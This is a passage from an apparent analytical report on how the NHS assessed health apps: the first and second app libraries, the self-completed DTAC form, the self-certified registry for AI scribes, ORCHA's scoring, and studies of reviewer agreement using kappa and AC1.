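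However, part of the gap probably comes from differences in where the researchers looked and what they counted. The bipolar study counted a privacy policy only if it was in the app or the app store description linked to it. Huckvale and colleagues also searched related websites and accepted general policies that never mentioned the app. Only 22 of the library's 79 apps, or 28 percent, had a policy inside the app. The library may have selected somewhat better apps, but these figures aren't enough to tell, and they don't cover encryption.

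According to the paper's discussion section, two thirds of the apps had no privacy policy, and health apps were little better than other apps in this respect. But its results show that two thirds of the apps did have one.

The study also covers only apps that were in the library in July 2013. By the summer of 2015 the library listed around 230 apps, according to Computing's *NHS Choices and now Apps*, so at least 140 had joined after the researchers drew their sample. Developers may have fixed the older apps by then too. This makes the study less useful for judging the library in 2015, but not for judging the original checks. The library was only four months old when the researchers sampled it, and few developers are likely to have removed encryption from their apps since the NHS reviewed them.

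### Why self-declaration missed the flaws

A small company that doesn't know its app sends passwords in plain text will honestly declare that the app complies with the law. Ken Munro of the security company Pen Test Partners told the BBC that apps often store personal data insecurely because developers don't understand the consequences of poor security. Huckvale also thought the flaws were more likely to be accidental than malicious. Self-declaration is least useful for this kind of flaw because the assessor learns only what the developer already knows.

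A correct declaration wouldn't have helped much either. A developer could truthfully declare that its app sent data, prove it had registered with the regulator and get the app listed, even if the app sent the data unencrypted. Huckvale and colleagues did not compare the declarations with the traffic they intercepted, so the number of developers who gave wrong answers is unknown.

On privacy, the library was to a large extent a checkbox exercise. Its criteria included compliance with the Data Protection Act, which requires safeguards against unauthorised access to personal data. Twenty-three of the apps tested, or 29 percent, sent strong identifiers without encryption. Huckvale and colleagues say only that the missing safeguards may have broken the law, and a court might have excused some of them. But it is hard to see how an app that sends passwords in plain text could meet the criterion,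 so a substantial minority of the apps probably failed a criterion that the NHS said they had met. Neither this study nor the later one on mental health apps tested the clinical safety review, which may have been more careful.

Testing could plausibly have prevented this, since many of the flaws were easy to find, but the study can't prove it without a comparison scheme that tested its apps. The researchers knew of no independent test of the apps certified by AppSaludable, a Spanish programme that combined self-assessment with a formal evaluation. The tests would also have to be good enough, since Happtique had hired a testing company and still certified two apps with similar flaws.

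Workload may also have been a cause. After the library closed, Diarmaid Crean of Public Health England, who was helping to design its replacement, told a conference that once the library was "hit by volume", its managers had to lower their standards so far that many apps weren't thoroughly appraised. Digital Health News doesn't report when this happened. If it happened after the library had grown, it can't explain the flaws among the first 88 apps.

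The campaign group medConfidential thought the criterion itself was too low. Under the Data Protection Act, a developer could bury a statement about selling data deep in the terms of use and still comply. In *If they’re ‘appy and you’re worried clap your hands…*, the group argued that this might satisfy an app store but was not good enough for something the NHS endorsed. It also wanted each app's page to name the person responsible for the app's quality, just as a pharmacy displays the name of the pharmacist in charge. These demands are reasonable, but somebody would still have had to test the app to discover an unencrypted password.

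### Evidence that the mental health apps worked

An app can be private and safe without helping the people who use it. Leigh and Flatt (2015), in *App-based psychological interventions*, looked for evidence of benefit among the library's 27 mental health apps, 14 of which were for managing depression and anxiety. Only four of those 14 had any evidence of patient-reported results, and only two used validated measures such as the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, short questionnaires that the NHS uses to track both conditions.

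Leigh and Flatt concluded that the true clinical value of "over 85%" of the NHS's mental health apps was impossible to determine. The press repeated this figure widely. As the New Statesman explained, it refers to 12 of the 14 apps for depression and anxiety, and it doesn't cover the other 13 mental health apps. Leigh and Flatt checked what evidence the apps offered and did not test whether anyone got better, so the figure doesn't show that the 12 apps were useless.

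They also found one encouraging case, an app in the library with a reported recovery rate of 58 percent among its users, compared with an average of 44 percent in the NHS's own talking therapy programme over the same period. But the app's users may have been less ill to begin with or differed from the programme's patients in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the app was better. Flatt disclosed in the article that he was a director of a company that sold therapy through technology.

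The NHS never asked developers to show that their apps worked, so the library's reviewers could have applied every criterion perfectly and still approved most of these apps without evidence of clinical benefit. Phil Booth, medConfidential's coordinator, told Digital Health News that the NHS had basically said only that "at least it won't kill you". He compared this to a phase I clinical trial, which mainly tests whether a new drug is safe.

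Many users would have missed this distinction. The launch announcement had said that the apps would help people manage their health, and a patient who sees an anxiety app on an NHS website may well assume that somebody has checked whether it helps with anxiety. Leigh and Flatt worried that people waiting for treatment would spend money on apps that didn't work and become more anxious, but they offered no data on how often this happened. They wanted the NHS to remove apps without evidence and suggested teaching users to look for signs of quality before downloading. They gave Happtique's certification as an example, although Happtique had suspended it almost two years earlier.

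### How far people followed the library

NHS England told Digital Health News that the library received about 12,000 hits a month. NHS England had no download figures because people downloaded the apps from external sites, so it couldn't tell whether a listing led anyone to install an app, or how many people were using an app that it later removed.

NHS therapists seem to have paid the library little attention. Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *E-therapies in England for stress, anxiety or depression*, asked mental health services in early 2015 which digital therapies they used or recommended. They received answers covering 191 local talking therapy services and all 51 mental health trusts. They also found 26 apps for depression, anxiety or stress in the library, 21 of which no service or trust reported using. The most popular programme, Living Life to the Full, was not in the library,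 though 94 of the 191 services used it.

This suggests that a listing had little influence on professionals, although the requests were about web-based programmes and most of the library's mental health apps ran on phones, so the services may have left some out of their answers. The public may still have used the library, which was meant to help people choose apps for themselves.

### Removals and closure

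Huckvale and colleagues finished testing in January 2014 and gave the library details of the vulnerabilities in November 2014. They did not name the apps publicly, to protect people still using them. The press reported the findings when the paper came out in September 2015. NHS Choices said it had removed some apps and contacted the developers of others to insist on updates. Cooper (2015) wrote in *Health apps approved by NHS 'may put users at risk'* that a number of apps were understood to have been removed because of the researchers' warning. Neither NHS Choices nor Cooper gave dates, so it is unclear how long the flawed apps stayed in the library after November 2014. If developers did repair their apps, they did so because outsiders had tested them, as with MyNetDiary after Smith's test.

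Complaints from the public didn't bring quick action either. In 2015 medConfidential reported problems with several apps through the feedback forms on the library's website, and six weeks later it had received no reply. NHS England removed two of the apps, Kvetch and Doctoralia, only after Computing had spoken to the group. Spotting the problems with these two took no technical skill. According to medConfidential's *There's an app for that?*, Kvetch called itself an experiment and proposed to "make sickness social", while Doctoralia, a service for finding doctors, listed at least one who had died.

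On 9 October 2015, Digital Health News' *NHS health apps library to close* (2015) reported that the library would close a week later. The library's website said that a "period of testing" had ended, and NHS England described the library as a pilot whose lessons would feed into a new way of endorsing apps. Bennion and colleagues write instead that it closed after two papers, one by Huckvale and colleagues and one by Leigh and Flatt, had criticised its methods. Leigh and Flatt's paper appeared on 12 October, so its publication can't have prompted the announcement.

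The official explanation is partly credible. The review process was unfinished at the launch, and the NHS had begun piloting its replacement in September 2015. Developers would still assess their own apps first, but reviewers would then verify the answers, according to the government's guidance for *Health app reviewers*. So the NHS may well have planned to replace the library anyway, and the bad publicity may only have made it close sooner.

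The launch announcement referred to a stamp of approval and didn't call the library a pilot. In September 2015, however, NHS Choices said that the apps were "not formally 'accredited' or 'endorsed'". Booth argued that if the library really was a pilot, every page should have said so in big red letters.

The NHS asked developers to take down any logos, links and references to the library. On the day it closed, medConfidential said it was unclear how NHS England would notify patients using apps that had lost their approval. One such app was My Sex Doctor, which gave sex advice to teenagers. In a presentation, its makers had written of their users, "Once gained their trust we can leverage it for commercial purposes". The NHS had already withdrawn the app from the library, but according to medConfidential it was still on sale in commercial app stores and still claimed NHS endorsement.

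## NHS app checks since 2017: the Apps Library, ORCHA scores and the DTAC form

The NHS opened a second app library in 2017 and closed it in December 2021. The hospitals and other NHS bodies that buy health software now do most of the checking, using a form called the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which the manufacturer fills in. Many also use scores from ORCHA, the British company whose ratings turned out to be unrelated to app store star ratings.

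### The Apps Library and its questionnaire

The new library had much the same purpose as the old one. Hunt (2019), who managed it, writes in *NHS Apps Library* that it aimed to help people find trusted apps "assessed by the NHS as clinically safe and secure to use". The library reached 70 apps in the summer of 2018, far fewer than the first library had listed by 2015. According to ITPro's *NHS calls for developers to submit digital healthcare apps*, the outside company Our Mobile Health worked with the NHS on the assessment process, and the NHS hoped that more outside assessors would speed it up.

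Developers had to complete a long questionnaire, the NHS's *Digital Assessment Questions V2.2* (2019). It began with ten eligibility questions, such as whether a medical device was registered with the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The developer then described the company and the product, including everything the app calculated, who would use it and how it made money.

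The assessment covered whether the app worked, which the first library had ignored. Developers stated the app's clinical benefits and how soon users could expect them. They picked their type of evidence from a list that ran from expert opinion to systematic reviews of randomised trials, and uploaded the documents. A developer with no evidence had to explain why, so the evidence question didn't automatically exclude apps like the 12 for depression and anxiety whose listing in the first library had been an embarrassment.

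The questionnaire also asked for a guest login so that assessors could open the product and compare it with the developer's answers. This was better than relying on the answers alone, but assessors with a login can see only what is on the screen. Researchers found the unencrypted passwords in the first library's apps by intercepting the apps' network traffic.

The NHS once removed ten apps from its library because they had failed to go through data protection checks, according to HSJ's *‘Couch to 5k’ among 10 apps pulled from NHS app library*. One of them was Couch to 5K, a popular running programme for beginners. The wording suggests the apps were listed without completing the checks, not that assessors found them leaking data.

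### Why the NHS closed the library

The NHS said in its closure notice that it would link to recommended apps throughout its website instead, to make its recommendations as helpful as possible to people who came there for advice. Someone reading about insomnia, for example, could find a sleep app on the same page. The notice didn't mention any problem with the assessments.

The change also meant that NHS clinical policy teams chose which apps to recommend, whereas developers had previously applied to the library. The apps still had to meet technical and safety standards. This should reduce adverse selection, since weak developers can no longer apply for a badge. But the teams may never hear of a good app from an unknown company.

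PAGB, the trade association for consumer health companies, asked the NHS to bring the library back. According to HBW Insight's *UK Health Service Not Taking Full Advantage Of Digital Self-Care Apps*, PAGB argued that people felt overwhelmed by online health information and didn't know which sources to trust. PAGB's members sell self-care products and might gain from a listing, but patients had made the same complaint to the NHS before the first library opened.

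### How the DTAC works

NHSX, then the NHS's technology unit, published the DTAC in February 2021, ten months before the library closed. PublicTechnology describes the DTAC as a checklist for suppliers to download and fill out. It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, usability and accessibility, and interoperability (how well a product exchanges data with other systems). In the original form, usability and accessibility received a score and the other four areas were pass or fail.

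*DTAC What is it* (2023), a presentation by the regional NHS innovation body Health Innovation NENC, compares the DTAC to a driver's licence, an insurance certificate and an MOT certificate, which shows that a car has passed Britain's annual roadworthiness test. The MOT comparison is too generous, because a mechanic inspects the car, while manufacturers fill in the DTAC form themselves.

NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* sets out the current rules. The manufacturer must keep an up-to-date form and supporting documents for each version of its product and provide them on request. The buyer assesses them, using a suitable specialist for each area, such as a clinical safety officer or a cyber security manager, and records the version number and the result. The buyer should check again when a document expires or an upgrade changes something. The DTAC applies to software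 for patients and staff, from wellbeing apps to AI tools that support diagnosis. Products that count as medical devices must also comply with device law.

This arrangement has a clear advantage over a seal like TRUSTe's because the assessor is the customer, who doesn't depend on the manufacturer's fees and suffers the consequences of a bad decision. Tying the form to a version is also sensible. However, the evidence is still mostly paperwork, and every buyer has to review it separately, so if 50 hospitals want the same app, 50 teams may assess the same form.

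The technology trade association techUK complains that NHS organisations interpret the DTAC differently, so a product can be compliant in one part of the system and not in another. It wants the government to consider "passporting", in which NHS organisations would accept each other's assessments. This would save work, but a careless assessor's mistakes would also affect the other organisations that relied on them.

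The DTAC has no official badge. NHS England doesn't endorse any outside company's DTAC certificates and tells buyers considering one to make sure they trust the company's methods. A supplier that calls its product "DTAC compliant" may therefore mean that a hospital accepted the form, that a private company did, or only that the supplier thinks its answers meet the criteria.

ORCHA is one of the companies that assess products against the DTAC for NHS organisations. It advertises that it can help them reach "100% DTAC compliance" across all their products. It could do this honestly by getting suppliers to fix products that fall short, but a buyer should ask what happens to those that can't be fixed.

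### The shorter form of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, NHS England introduced a new DTAC form with 25 percent fewer questions and told everyone to stop using the old one by 6 April. It wanted to make the process "simpler and less demanding" for industry and the NHS, and the NHS Innovation Service's *Updated NHS England Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form and guidance* (2026) says the new form does so while maintaining patient safety.

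The cut is smaller than it sounds because NHS England removed questions that suppliers already answer elsewhere, such as in the NHS's data security toolkit or a questionnaire for medical device makers. It also removed some overlap with medical device law. Little is lost if those other checks work. However, the clinical safety officer named in the form no longer has to take NHS Digital's training course, which removes a safeguard.

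Even with a shorter form, buyers still repeat each other's assessments. NHS England says it is exploring a central store for completed forms and a certification scheme that would spare buyers some of the work. Such a scheme would bring back something like the Apps Library's assessment, but for buyers.

### Nobody in government knew which products complied

In March 2022 the health minister Gillian Keegan told Parliament that the DTAC was not yet mandatory. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services* (2022), was about a national list of companies from which the NHS could buy online and video consultations. The government knew of only one company on the list, Push Doctor, that had met the DTAC. Other NHS bodies might have approved more of the companies, but the government had no central record.

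A member of Parliament later asked when each supplier of digital services for patients had become compliant. The government replied that this information was "not held centrally", according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. The government gave the same reply when asked which suppliers did not comply and how many contracts they had won.

The NHS began its first Digital Health Technology Standards Audit in October 2022. Every NHS organisation had to list its digital products and report whether anyone had assessed them against the DTAC. Organisations that found gaps had to plan how to fix them and consider contractual action against suppliers that still fell short. The minister Will Quince said there were no plans to publish the results (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2022). He instead promised a public directory of compliant products, which PublicTechnology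 reported as an ambition for late 2023/24.

Without a public list of the products that have passed, an outsider can hardly test whether the DTAC is a checkbox exercise. Kit Huckvale's team could test the first NHS library because anyone could see which apps had passed. To do the same for the DTAC, a researcher would have to ask each hospital which products and versions it had approved, then obtain copies of them.

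Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues report in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. They asked about two safety standards that the law requires. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to document how it has identified and reduced the risks of its product. DCB0160 requires each organisation that uses the product to do the same for its own setting.

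The 178 organisations that provided data reported 14,747 products in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Of the products whose safety status the organisations knew, 17.3 percent had documents for both standards and 70.1 percent had documents for neither. Thirteen organisations said that all their products were fully covered.

The DTAC includes only the manufacturer's standard and covers several other subjects, so these figures don't measure compliance with it. A missing document also doesn't prove that a product is dangerous. Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* notes that some of the researchers work for digital health companies, but the numbers came from the NHS organisations. They suggest that many buyers are not doing the checks the DTAC depends on. Some may not know which products they use, since 21 of the 134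 hospital and community trusts that gave a figure reported ten products or fewer, while the average was 107.

Staffing is probably part of the reason. A survey described in EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* found that the average NHS trust had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, and that many officers also had clinical duties. With 107 products per trust, that is about 80 products per full-time officer. Even a carefully designed form won't help much if officers don't have time to read it.

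### The self-certified registry for AI note-taking tools

NHS England also uses self-certification for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical notes. It launched a public registry of 19 suppliers on 16 January 2026. Its announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), urged NHS organisations to use the registry and said that the technology "uses AI to accurately generate real-time transcriptions".

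The application rules are in NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026). A supplier must submit, among other things:

- a completed DTAC assessment with its supporting documents
- proof of registration with the MHRA as a class I medical device
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, for which a case study is enough
- a document on the model's accuracy, limits and bias
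- videos of up to three minutes showing each feature
- a signed declaration about what the product can do

An NHS purchasing team then reviews the submission "for completeness" within two weeks and gives feedback on the videos. The rules don't include a test in which the team runs the software on a recorded consultation and counts the errors. The other documents add less outside checking than they might seem to, because the manufacturer fills in the DTAC form and makers of class I devices declare their own conformity. The supplier also chooses what to show in the videos.

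Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026), where NHS England tells buyers that "all assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation". The registry listed 30 suppliers by 8 October 2026. Buyers can ask to see the evidence, which saves them from collecting it themselves, but the public can see only the suppliers' names.

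The launch announcement also cited a study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, which covered more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites. Clinicians who used an AI scribe spent 23.5 percent more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2 percent shorter. But these results cover only one tool and only measure time, so they don't show that the other suppliers' tools save as much, or how often any of the tools records the wrong drug.

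Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found this kind of error. The article also says that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device, which seems to contradict the registry's requirement of class I registration. It may mean that no outside body has approved them, which would be true of a class I device. Either way, the errors don't show that registered products break the registry's rules, because the rules require only a document about accuracy and the published notice sets no maximum error rate.

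### How ORCHA scores an app

ORCHA does more of the checking itself. *The Quality and Characteristics of Digital Mental Health Apps*, by Zych, Bond and colleagues, reports that ORCHA works with 70 percent of NHS organisations in England and supplies many of them with libraries of recommended apps. Two reviewers, each trained for about six months, assess every app, and a third joins only if they disagree. The assessment has roughly 300 questions, most with yes-or-no answers, though ORCHA's website now gives the total as more than 350.

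According to *Grouping Digital Health Apps Based on Their Quality and User Ratings*, by Marek Zych, Bond and colleagues, ORCHA starts every app with 65 points out of 100 in each of three areas: clinical assurance, data privacy and user experience. Good answers add "value points" and bad ones subtract "risk points". For example, an app that stores personal data gains points if it shows its privacy policy when someone first opens it, and loses points if the policy is hard to find. ORCHA then combines the three results into one score.

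The pass mark, which ORCHA agreed with the NHS in 2020, is also 65. Roughly, an app passes if its strengths at least make up for its weaknesses. But whatever its strengths, it can't score above 65 if it has no privacy policy, has no relevant evidence or is a medical device without the required certification. An app can still be recommended if it scores below 65 in one area. If the three areas counted equally, an app with 80 for user experience, 70 for clinical assurance and 50 for privacy would pass with 67. A patient who saw only the total wouldn't know that privacy was the weak point.

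The evidence an app needs depends on what it does. An app that helps people manage their own wellness may get full points with a statement of user benefits, perhaps from a small pilot, and information checked by experts or against references. An app that treats or diagnoses a condition will probably need a full observational study or a randomised trial. This is reasonable, since a trial of every step counter would waste money, but it means 75 points can represent very different amounts of evidence.

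ORCHA says on its website that it reassesses an app whenever the relevant standards change or the developer updates it, but it gives no deadline. In principle, this is much better than a two-year certificate, but it is a lot of work. If each app were updated four times a year, a single year's 2,127 assessments would lead to about 8,500 reassessments a year, unless minor updates get a shorter check.

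In a statement published by Hywel Dda University Health Board, an NHS body in Wales, ORCHA says that its review "doesn't test all of the claims an app developer might make", because for some apps that would take a huge amount of testing. The review measures compliance with rules and good practice and offers a "proxy view" of whether an app is worth using. ORCHA adds that high compliance tends to go with higher quality, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from ORCHA's own scores.

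### What ORCHA found in 436 mental health apps

Zych and colleagues analysed ORCHA's assessments of 436 mental health apps. The study came out in May 2026, but the assessments date from 2021 and early 2022, so many of the apps have probably changed since. The median score was 60, and most of the apps scored below 65.

| Median score | All 436 apps | 332 lower-risk apps | 102 higher-risk apps |
|---|---|---|---|
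| Overall | 60 | 62 | 55 |
| User experience | 75.2 | 75.2 | 72.5 |
| Data privacy | 65.6 | 65 | 67.3 |
| Clinical assurance | 46.1 | 47.7 | 39.5 |

The higher-risk apps in the last column do things like guide treatment or help someone manage a specific condition. They face stricter evidence requirements, which may explain part of their lower score. Still, 21 of the 102 presented no evidence, and only 14 presented a randomised trial. Among all 436 apps, the most common kind of evidence was an indication that users liked the app or felt it helped. Only 27, or 6 percent, made the risks of using them clear.

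Apart from 30 apps used to pilot its questions, ORCHA worked through the most downloaded apps in each category, so most of the developers hadn't applied for review. This avoids the adverse selection seen at TRUSTe, and it means that popular apps did badly, not just obscure ones. ORCHA doesn't pass every app, unlike schemes that approve nearly every applicant. But a strict assessor can still reject the wrong apps, and the study didn't independently test those that passed.

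Co-author Tim Andrews works for ORCHA, which supplied the data. The paper lists this affiliation but declares no conflicts of interest. ORCHA sells app reviews, so a finding that most apps are poor suits it, although it might have preferred to leave out the study's oddest result, which concerns privacy.

### Why apps that collect more data scored higher

The researchers sorted 399 of the apps into two groups by the types of data they collected, such as email addresses, location and health details. They left out apps that gave no information about data collection or kept all data on the phone. The 182 apps in one group collected more types of data than the 217 in the other and had a higher median score, which is odd because the score includes privacy. Zych and colleagues say further analysis is needed to find out whether data collection itself contributed to the scores.

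The simplest explanation is app size. An app with user accounts, goal setting and online consultations needs more data than a collection of breathing exercises, and its developer is more likely to have a doctor on staff and a lawyer to write the privacy policy. The study's other results fit this explanation. Apps with goal setting or game-like features had a median score of 67.5, compared with 57 for the rest.

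The scoring may also contribute. Apps can earn points for properly handling the personal data they store, for instance by showing their privacy policy at the right moment. An app that stores very little may have fewer chances to earn them, even though it is the safer choice for someone worried about privacy.

ORCHA's records may also understate how much data some apps collect. The category "no information on data collection provided" suggests that reviewers relied at least partly on what developers disclosed. If so, an app that collects 15 types of data but mentions only three in its policy would appear to collect less than another that collects the same 15 and lists them all, which would also score well for openness. Incomplete policies were common in the first NHS library.

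These explanations could all be partly true, and none of them means that an app can raise its score just by asking for more data. Separating them would require intercepting what the apps send and comparing apps with similar features. Until then, people shouldn't take a high ORCHA score as a sign that an app collects little about them. Many of these apps gathered data that a mental health service may not need, with 53 percent using cookies or similar trackers and 49 percent collecting location.

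### Whether the reviews made apps better

In 2013, 67 percent of the tested apps in the first NHS library had some kind of privacy policy. In ORCHA's data from 2021, 97 percent of mental health apps had one that was clearly available (364 of the 374 for which reviewers answered the question). The two groups contain different apps, so these figures don't necessarily show progress. The European Union's strict privacy law, the GDPR, also took effect between the two studies and is a more obvious explanation for the difference than app reviews, though the reviews may have helped. Checking whether an app has a privacy policy also becomes less useful as more apps have one, and at 97 percent it hardly separates good apps from bad.

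ORCHA's website includes the story of David, who took part in a diabetes prevention programme, praised the recommendation process and is no longer in the prediabetic range. One person's recovery can't show what the app contributed, let alone what ORCHA's review of it contributed.

The published analyses of ORCHA's scores can't settle the question either. The studies by Zych and colleagues and by Marek Zych and colleagues, and the earlier study of star ratings, all used the same year of assessments and compared apps with each other. None tracked an app before and after its review, or compared reviewed apps with similar ones that ORCHA hadn't reviewed.

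ORCHA's records might allow a better test. The original data included second assessments of some apps, which Marek Zych and colleagues removed so that each app counted once. Comparing the first and second assessments would show which answers had changed. A researcher could then check whether the developers had changed the software or only supplied a missing document.

Researchers could use ORCHA's pass mark to study whether listing an app increases its downloads. An app with 64 points is probably about as good as one with 66, but only the one with 66 can appear in ORCHA's libraries. If downloads rose after the assessment for apps just above the pass mark but not for those just below it, the listing would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to use the scores from before developers contested them, because a developer whose app scored 64 has a strong incentive to find another document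 that would raise the score.

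## Whether expert reviewers of health apps agree

ORCHA's pass mark makes sense only if reviewers working independently would give the same app similar scores, which is called interrater reliability. Studies of health app reviewers have often found little of it. In one, six experts hardly agreed on which apps were easy to use. In another, three review websites published conflicting verdicts on the privacy of a brain training app with 42 million downloads. Reviewers agree more when they are trained and follow a detailed guide, but agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right.

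### How 90 percent agreement can be no better than chance

Suppose two reviewers look at the same 100 apps and answer yes or no to one question: does the app have a privacy policy?

| | Reviewer B: yes | Reviewer B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: yes | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Reviewer A: no | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The reviewers gave the same answer for 90 of the 100 apps, slightly fewer than would be expected by chance. Each reviewer said yes for 95 apps. Two people who said yes that often without opening any of the apps would both say yes 90.25 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both say no 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so they would agree 90.5 percent of the time.

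Chance-corrected agreement is what remains after subtracting the agreement that guessing would produce. The best-known measure is Cohen's kappa, for which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives this formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, so the two reviewers agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

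Another measure, Gwet's AC1, uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. When p is 0.95, chance agreement is only 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

Both results are correct. The two measures diverge when nearly all the answers are the same. If the reviewers had both said yes to 45 apps, both said no to 45 and split on the other ten as before, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.80. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat the low kappa as a flaw and describe the advantages of AC1. For a badge, however, the low kappa is informative. Reviewers A and B each found five apps without a privacy policy, but they never picked the same app. Someone who wants to know which apps lack a policy learns very little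 from these reviewers, and an AC1 of 0.89 does not show this.

The gap also appears in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) measured how consistently pairs of raters diagnosed personality disorders. For one pair and one disorder, kappa was 0.565, which is "moderate" agreement on a widely used scale, while AC1 was 0.757, which is "substantial". Gwet, who devised AC1, co-wrote the paper.

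Results from different statistics therefore can't be compared directly. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says this of kappa and AC1, and adds that the usual labels for kappa values are inappropriate for AC1. Landis and Koch, who proposed those labels, acknowledged that they were arbitrary. A third measure, Krippendorff's alpha, works with any number of reviewers and with missing answers. In the example above, it behaves like kappa, with a value of about -0.05.

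### Six experts and 20 apps

Powell, Torous and colleagues (2016), in *Interrater Reliability of mHealth App Rating Measures*, examined which questions about an app different experts answer the same way. They collected 22 measures from review websites and earlier research, then applied them to the top ten results for "depression" and the top ten for "smoking" in Apple's US app store.

The six reviewers, who included clinicians, technology experts and researchers, all co-wrote the study. They were told to spend several minutes on each app and to use only what the app and its store page showed. They received written definitions of the measures but no training, because the researchers wanted to imitate someone who reads about the measures and tries them out.

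The researchers counted an alpha above 0.667 as agreement. Only one of the 22 measures met that threshold across all 20 apps. The table shows nine of the measures.

| Measure | All 20 apps | Depression apps | Smoking apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactiveness and feedback | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Password protection | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Uploaded by a health care agency | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Number of consumer ratings | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
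| Privacy policy | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Encryption | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Ease of use | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Errors and performance problems | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The experts generally agreed more about whether an app had a certain feature than about how good it was. The exception was interactiveness, which is a matter of opinion but had the highest agreement. Powell and colleagues suggest that reviewers can judge interactiveness from the app as a whole but can easily miss a single feature on a quick look.

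Reviewers disagreed even on simple facts. They only had to look up the number of consumer ratings in the app store and put it into one of three bands, yet alpha was 0.59. The reviews took place over three months, so some figures may have changed in between. One reviewer twice reviewed the wrong app. Several smoking apps asked for a password only for their social network, and the reviewers had no rule for whether that counted as password protection.

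The perfect agreement on encryption in smoking apps is weaker evidence of reliable reviewing than it seems. Encryption isn't normally visible on the screen, and Powell's reviewers could go only by what the app or its store page mentioned. If neither mentioned encryption, all six may have answered no, whether or not the app encrypted its data.

Professional assessors would probably do better than six untrained experts working quickly. The study is more worrying for a doctor who tries out a few apps before recommending one, because a doctor would most want to judge effectiveness, ease of use and errors. Powell sat on the scientific advisory board of PsyberGuide, a review website that supplied six of the measures. None of those measures reached the threshold, so the connection doesn't seem to have biased the results in PsyberGuide's favor.

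### Three review websites and the most downloaded apps

Readers of a review website usually can't tell how another website would have rated the same app. Carlo, Hosseini Ghomi and colleagues (2019), in *By the numbers*, compared the expert reviews on PsyberGuide, MindTools and ORCHA for the 25 most downloaded mental health apps. They sorted every rating into a top, middle or bottom tier and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters. Kappa was 0.13 for user experience, 0.228 for credibility and evidence, and 0.147 for data use and security.

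The most downloaded app of all, Peak—Brain Training, shows what such low figures mean for a user:

| | MindTools | PsyberGuide | ORCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on Peak's data use and security | "Transparent" | "Unacceptable" | 23.5 out of 30 |
| Tier | Top | Bottom | Top |
| Apps reviewed, out of the top 25 | 14 | 19 | 22 |
| Mean age of these reviews | 714 days | 598 days | 109 days |
| Website visits in three months | 22,780 | 68,041 | 40,527 |

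Part of the disagreement comes from the comparison itself. The three websites used different scales, which Carlo and colleagues had to convert. They kept ORCHA's green, yellow and red bands, for example, but ranked most PsyberGuide scores against other apps on that site. Only 12 of the apps had ratings from all three websites for user experience, 11 for data use and six for evidence. Kappa also tends to be low when one answer dominates, as in the worked example, and 35 of the 54 ratings for user experience were in the top tier. This explanation is weaker for data use and security, where the ratings were more evenly spread and kappa was still only 0.147.

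The websites also measured slightly different things. ORCHA's category was called data security, while MindTools rated how well an app explained its privacy practices and PsyberGuide rated transparency. But this difference can't easily explain the opposite verdicts on Peak, because they came from the two websites with the most similar categories.

The age of the reviews may explain more. Carlo and colleagues measured each review's age as of 15 April 2019. The average MindTools review dated from about May 2017 and the average PsyberGuide review from August 2017, before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and many developers rewrote their privacy policies for it. ORCHA's average review dated from December 2018, and half of its reviews were no more than 38 days old on the April date. The paper doesn't give the dates of the three Peak reviews, so it is unclear whether the reviewers disagreed or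 had read different policies. The reason made little difference to users, because all three verdicts were online at the same time.

Few people seem to have seen any of these ratings. The three websites together had about 131,000 visits, including repeat visits, between November 2018 and January 2019. The meditation app Headspace alone had roughly 1.8 million users in one month. The website count may miss people who saw ORCHA's ratings elsewhere, such as in an app library run for a health service. Still, Carlo and colleagues conclude that many people probably look for guidance outside the rating websites.

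The websites agreed to some extent. Headspace was the only app that all three put in the top tier for evidence. A reader who finds the same answer on several websites learns more than one who reads a single review, provided the websites didn't all rely on the same information.

### Five organisations test the European specification

CEN ISO/TS 82304-2, the specification behind the European A to E label, can work across borders only if assessors in different countries reach the same answers. Frey and colleagues tested this between November 2022 and April 2024 with five assessment organisations from the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Canada and France. For each of the 24 apps, two organisations received the same documents from the developer and assessed the app without seeing each other's answers.

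After each round, the assessors met to discuss their disagreements, and the researchers rewrote the handbook that tells assessors when to answer yes. The researchers used AC1 to measure agreement on the 69 questions that count towards the grade.

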